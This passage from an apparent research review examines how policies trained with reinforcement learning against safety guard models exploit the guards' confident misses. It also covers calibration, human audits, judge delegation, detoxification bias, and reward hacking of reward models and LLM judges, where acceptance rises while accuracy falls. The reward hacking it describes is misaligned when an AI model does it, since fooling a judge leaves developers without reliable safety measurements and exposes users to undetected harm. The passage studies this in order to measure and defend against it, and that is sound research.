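Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a guard is right on 94 per cent of 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.98, and on 65 per cent of another 200 with an average confidence of 0.70. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.042.

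In the test by Lee and colleagues, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. Yet Jev confidently missed about as much harm as they did. Both results are possible because most of the test responses are harmless. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 responses and wrong about 30 of them, an error rate of 2.3 per cent, which is consistent with confidence of at least 93 per cent. But all 30 errors were among the 267 harmful responses, and ECE doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

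Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found much worse calibration. Across nine guard models, the average ECE on four response benchmarks ranged from 0.114 to 0.280, and most of the guards they examined closely gave most of their verdicts with over 90 per cent confidence. On WildGuardTest responses, they measured an ECE of 0.111 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.159 for WildGuard, two to three times what Lee and colleagues reported for the same guards on almost the same test. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from how each team prompted the guards. The gap suggests treating any single ECE figure with caution.

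Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error ranged from 0.171 to 0.365 depending on which of ten chat models wrote the responses. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, so a guard that was well calibrated on the starting model's text may be badly calibrated after 300 training steps.

Recalibrating the guard would have limited benefit. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the guard's logits by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps the responses in the same order. A harmful response that scored better than a safe one still does, so GRPO still favours it.

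### The share and the amount of missed harm

To see whether training exploits confident misses, Lee and colleagues track two quantities over the responses to harmful prompts. The first is the *share* of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. The second is the *amount*, which counts the same misses as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts. The two are linked by

$$\text{amount} = \text{share} \times \text{harmful rate}$$

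where the harmful rate is the fraction of all these responses that are harmful.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to harmful prompts at each stage.

| | Harmful | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| After training, case A | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
| After training, case B | 60 | 24 | 40% | 2.4% |

In case A, training removed most of the harm that the judge detects and some of the harm it misses. The undetected share of the remaining harm rose only because detected harm fell faster. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. In case B, the policy produces more undetected harm than it did before training, which they call escape. Total harm fell and the undetected share rose in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes them.

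As training reduces the harm that the judge detects, the share of remaining harm that it misses will almost inevitably rise. If training eliminated all the detectable harm and left the rest unchanged, that share would reach 100 per cent without the policy having exploited anything. The policy has exploited the judge's errors only if the amount of missed harm also rises.

### What happened in training

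Measuring the training judge's misses requires a separate judge to decide which responses are harmful. Lee and colleagues used two reference judges that played no part in the reward: the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299. The table shows percentages for some of the Llama runs, as labelled by Qwen3Guard.

| Reward and seed | Harmful rate | Share | Amount |
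|---|---|---|---|
| Jev probability, 42 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Jev probability, 43 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Jev binary, 42 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Jev binary, 43 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |
| WildGuard probability, 42 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 55.2 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| WildGuard probability, 43 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.16 → 0.21 |

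The probability reward from Jev produced concentration. Lee and colleagues trained 11 policies with it across both models, including runs with a helpfulness grade and runs with other KL settings. The amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in ten. The run with the highest learning rate did no worse than the others. Its amount fell from 1.91 to 0.77 per cent, so a higher learning rate did not lead the policy to exploit Jev's errors at this length of training.

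Training with the binary reward from the same judge increased escape significantly in both seeds, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Escape also increased with gpt-oss as the reference. Both policies still became safer on HarmBench, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted them.

One possible explanation is that the two rewards score a confident miss differently. Suppose a group contains seven refusals with a *p* of 0.001 and one confident miss with a *p* of 0.05. The binary reward gives all eight responses 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. The probability reward gives the refusals 0.999 and the miss 0.95. After rescaling, the miss gets an advantage of −2.65, the same penalty as if Jev had caught it. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn noise into large updates, but here it would correct the judge's error. This works only if Jev tends to give the responses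 it misses a slightly higher *p* than refusals, and Lee and colleagues do not report whether it does.

The evidence that 0/1 rewards in general cause escape is weaker. When 0/1 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini replaced Jev's probability, escape rose on Llama, but not significantly, and fell on Qwen. Nobody has run the binary version of Jev's reward on Qwen. When Lee and colleagues split the Llama results by topic after the fact, the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, which were about a tenth of the harmful prompts. The gpt-oss labels showed no significant change on those prompts, so this result depends on one reference judge.

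In the WildGuard runs, whether missed harm increased depends on which reference model labels the responses. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the policies had almost stopped producing harm, and the amount that WildGuard missed stayed flat. By gpt-oss's labels, the harm that WildGuard missed rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent in the first seed and from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent in the second, but only the first rise is significant. One type of response accounts for most of the increase, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 examples of it from late in training unsafe. Both policies also ended with worse StrongREJECT scores than before training, which supports gpt-oss's labels, but no person has checked the responses.

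### What people thought of the missed harm

Lee and colleagues then had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability reward and the stronger KL penalty. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses even though Qwen3Guard had flagged them as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of the 60 (13.3 per cent, 95 per cent interval 5.0 to 23.3). When Jev and Qwen3Guard both called a response safe, people nearly always agreed.

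The real amounts of missed harm are therefore probably much smaller than those in the table. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstate confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. If that factor stayed constant during training, it would not affect whether missed harm rises or falls. But the audit covers only the end of training, so it can't show whether the factor was the same at the start. It also includes none of the binary or WildGuard runs, where a human check would have been most useful.

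The two annotators also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they differed, one designated annotator's label counted. If a "harmful" label from either annotator had been enough, the figure would have been 33.3 per cent instead of 13.3. The two annotators never both labelled a confident miss harmful. Much of what the judge "misses" may be text about which reasonable people disagree, which is less alarming than a policy that has learned to hide dangerous instructions.

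### Calling in a stronger judge

One remedy is to send doubtful cases to a better judge. Lee and colleagues tried this in their delegation runs, where GPT-4o-mini judged the responses for which Jev's judgment was uncertain.

The second judge sees only the responses about which Jev is unsure, so it cannot correct Jev's confident misses. Adding it also made the policies more cautious. The two Llama policies refused 49.7 and 39.3 per cent of the safe prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 25.6 and 15.7 per cent without the second judge, and they were not clearly safer on HarmBench. False alarms may be one cause. In the human audit, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses about which Jev was unsure but also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine and flagged 26 per cent of the harmless ones.

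Sending every response to the second judge would not have helped much either. Besides the eight confident misses already mentioned, the audit found two that Qwen3Guard had also passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten. Two far more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, caught the same one and missed the other nine.

Lee and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot that even frontier models share. But the sample has only ten responses, and one of the two annotators had declined to call each of them harmful. A frontier model that passes them therefore agrees with one annotator's label and not the other's. The result does show that using a larger judge won't settle such cases. A developer first has to decide what counts as harmful and write that into the judge's instructions.

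Raising the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 also cuts the share of harmful WildGuardTest responses that Jev confidently misses, from 11.2 to 1.9 per cent. But the higher threshold sends 63 per cent of all responses to the second judge, which removes most of the saving from using the cheap judge.

### One guard as reward, evaluator and filter

The guard that supplied the reward should not be the only evaluator of the trained policy. It counts the harmful responses it confidently misses as safe, so its results can't distinguish a policy that exploits its errors from one that has become harmless. The Qwen team graded its policies with other models for this reason. Using a different guard only reduces the problem, because guards miss many of the same harmful responses. Late in the first WildGuard run, Qwen3Guard rated 0.4 per cent of responses harmful, while the figures from gpt-oss imply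 about 3 per cent. Evaluation therefore needs at least two judges of different kinds, and some human labels to check which is more accurate.

Using the same guard for training and as the deployment filter raises a different problem. In that WildGuard run, the figures from gpt-oss imply that training cut the model's harmful rate from about 9.8 per cent to 3 per cent. But the rate of harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, so with WildGuard as the only filter, users would have seen more of this kind of harm after training than before. WildGuard would already have blocked most of the harm that training removed.

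A developer doesn't always need to change the filter after training. With Jev's probability reward, Jev confidently passed less harm after training, so a system that used Jev as its filter should also have let less of this harm through. But a developer can't assume this will happen. Ball and Haupt, who used Llama Guard 2 as both reward and filter, didn't measure whether confidently missed harm had increased. A second filter would help, but perhaps with only half of the misses. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and it raises more false alarms, so it would also block some good answers.

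### Side effects of optimising a toxicity score

A classifier's false alarms can shape a model as well as its misses, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They tried three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its outputs, and steering its text away from toxicity during generation. None of these methods was reinforcement learning, but all of them used a classifier's score to decide what the model should write.

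For prompts that were not themselves toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44 per cent to 1 per cent when all three methods were combined. Human raters also found the text less toxic. But when they looked at the outputs that still scored as highly toxic after strong detoxification, they judged most of them harmless. Detoxification had removed the clearest cases, on which the classifier and the raters agreed, and left mostly the classifier's mistakes. Lee and colleagues found the opposite error, with the remaining harm concentrated in responses that the judge wrongly passed.

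The mistakes affected some groups more than others. The model trained on the most heavily filtered data used the word "gay" in 30 per cent of the outputs that still scored as toxic. It had also become worse at predicting text in general, most of all text about women and ethnic minorities and tweets in African-American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage and traces it to training data in which toxic labels correlate with minority dialect and mentions of minority identity. The paper warns that people may have to change how they write, or hide who they are, to get good results from the model.

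Average measures can miss this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it can't raise the average loss on a text of $n$ tokens by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

per token. For a 200-token text and an $\varepsilon$ of one quarter, the limit is 0.007 nats. A filter could reject three quarters of everything written about female actors and the model's loss would barely change. The same reasoning applies to the KL penalty in guard-only training, because dropping a topic costs little divergence if the topic is rare. Over-refusal tests catch some of this, but only on the topics they include. No guard-only study discussed so far has checked whether the trained policy serves some groups of users worse than others.

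### Would a preference-trained reward model protect the policy?

Policies also exploit errors in learned reward models, as Gao and colleagues showed with preference-trained scorers in 2022. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one policy to search for weaknesses in a reward model, such as a preference for flattery or long answers, and a second model to detect them. A policy trained to exploit the reward model on code also became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for sycophancy. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that this exploitation of errors is worst when the reward model is small or has little training data.

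A safety classifier has no obvious reason to prefer long or flattering answers, so it may make different errors from a learned reward model, which would be a reason to combine the two. Combining several scorers of the same kind has had mixed results. In a review of earlier work, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that averaging reward models with separate pretraining works better than averaging ones that differ only in their fine-tuning, but that even separately pretrained models share some errors, which the policy learns to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averages the judgments of four language models on school mathematics. The reward became smoother and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

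*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the quality of a single judge matters. The task is again school mathematics, and the judges are general language models asked whether a solution is correct, without seeing the right answer. The reward is a rescaled probability of "yes", much like the reward from a guard model. The experiments cover 12 combinations of policy and judge, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained using GRPO without a KL penalty.

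None of the 12 gained more than four percentage points in average accuracy, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In one of the worst cases, training against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge cut the smaller policy's accuracy from 33 to 9 per cent, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68 to 100 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, accuracy stayed at 33 per cent and acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the smaller policy still made no clear gain, but the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's errors had limited its improvement.

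To measure how deeply the policy fools the judge, Wang uses

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. An $h$ of 1 means the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone was a poor guide. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with an $h$ of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. An AI agent ran these experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and each combination had only two to four runs.

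These policies exploited their judges far more than Lee and colleagues' policies exploited Jev. The missing KL penalty and the smaller models may partly explain this, but safety training also gives a policy less incentive to fool its judge. A policy that can't solve a maths problem can earn the reward only by fooling the judge, whereas a policy facing a harmful request can always refuse and earn nearly the full reward without doing so.

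If this is right, a reward that discourages refusals also pushes the policy to exploit the guard's errors. The Qwen team's hybrid policy had to find responses that were neither refusals nor flagged by the guard. The larger Qwen judge rated far more of the hybrid policy's responses unsafe than the guard-only policy's, which fits that explanation. Adding a preference-trained reward model in this way solves the refusal problem but may increase exploitation of the guard's errors. Lee and colleagues' helpfulness grade avoids this risk because it applies only to harmless prompts, and missed harm fell in all four runs that used it.

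No study appears to have trained the same policy against a guard and against a reward model and measured how far it exploits each one's errors. Ball and Haupt trained with both, but they measured only the harm that got through the filter. The share and amount that Lee and colleagues track can't be applied unchanged to a reward model, because it has no cutoff for passing a response. A measure that works for both would be how often a harmful response outscores a safe response to the same prompt, counted at the start and end of training.
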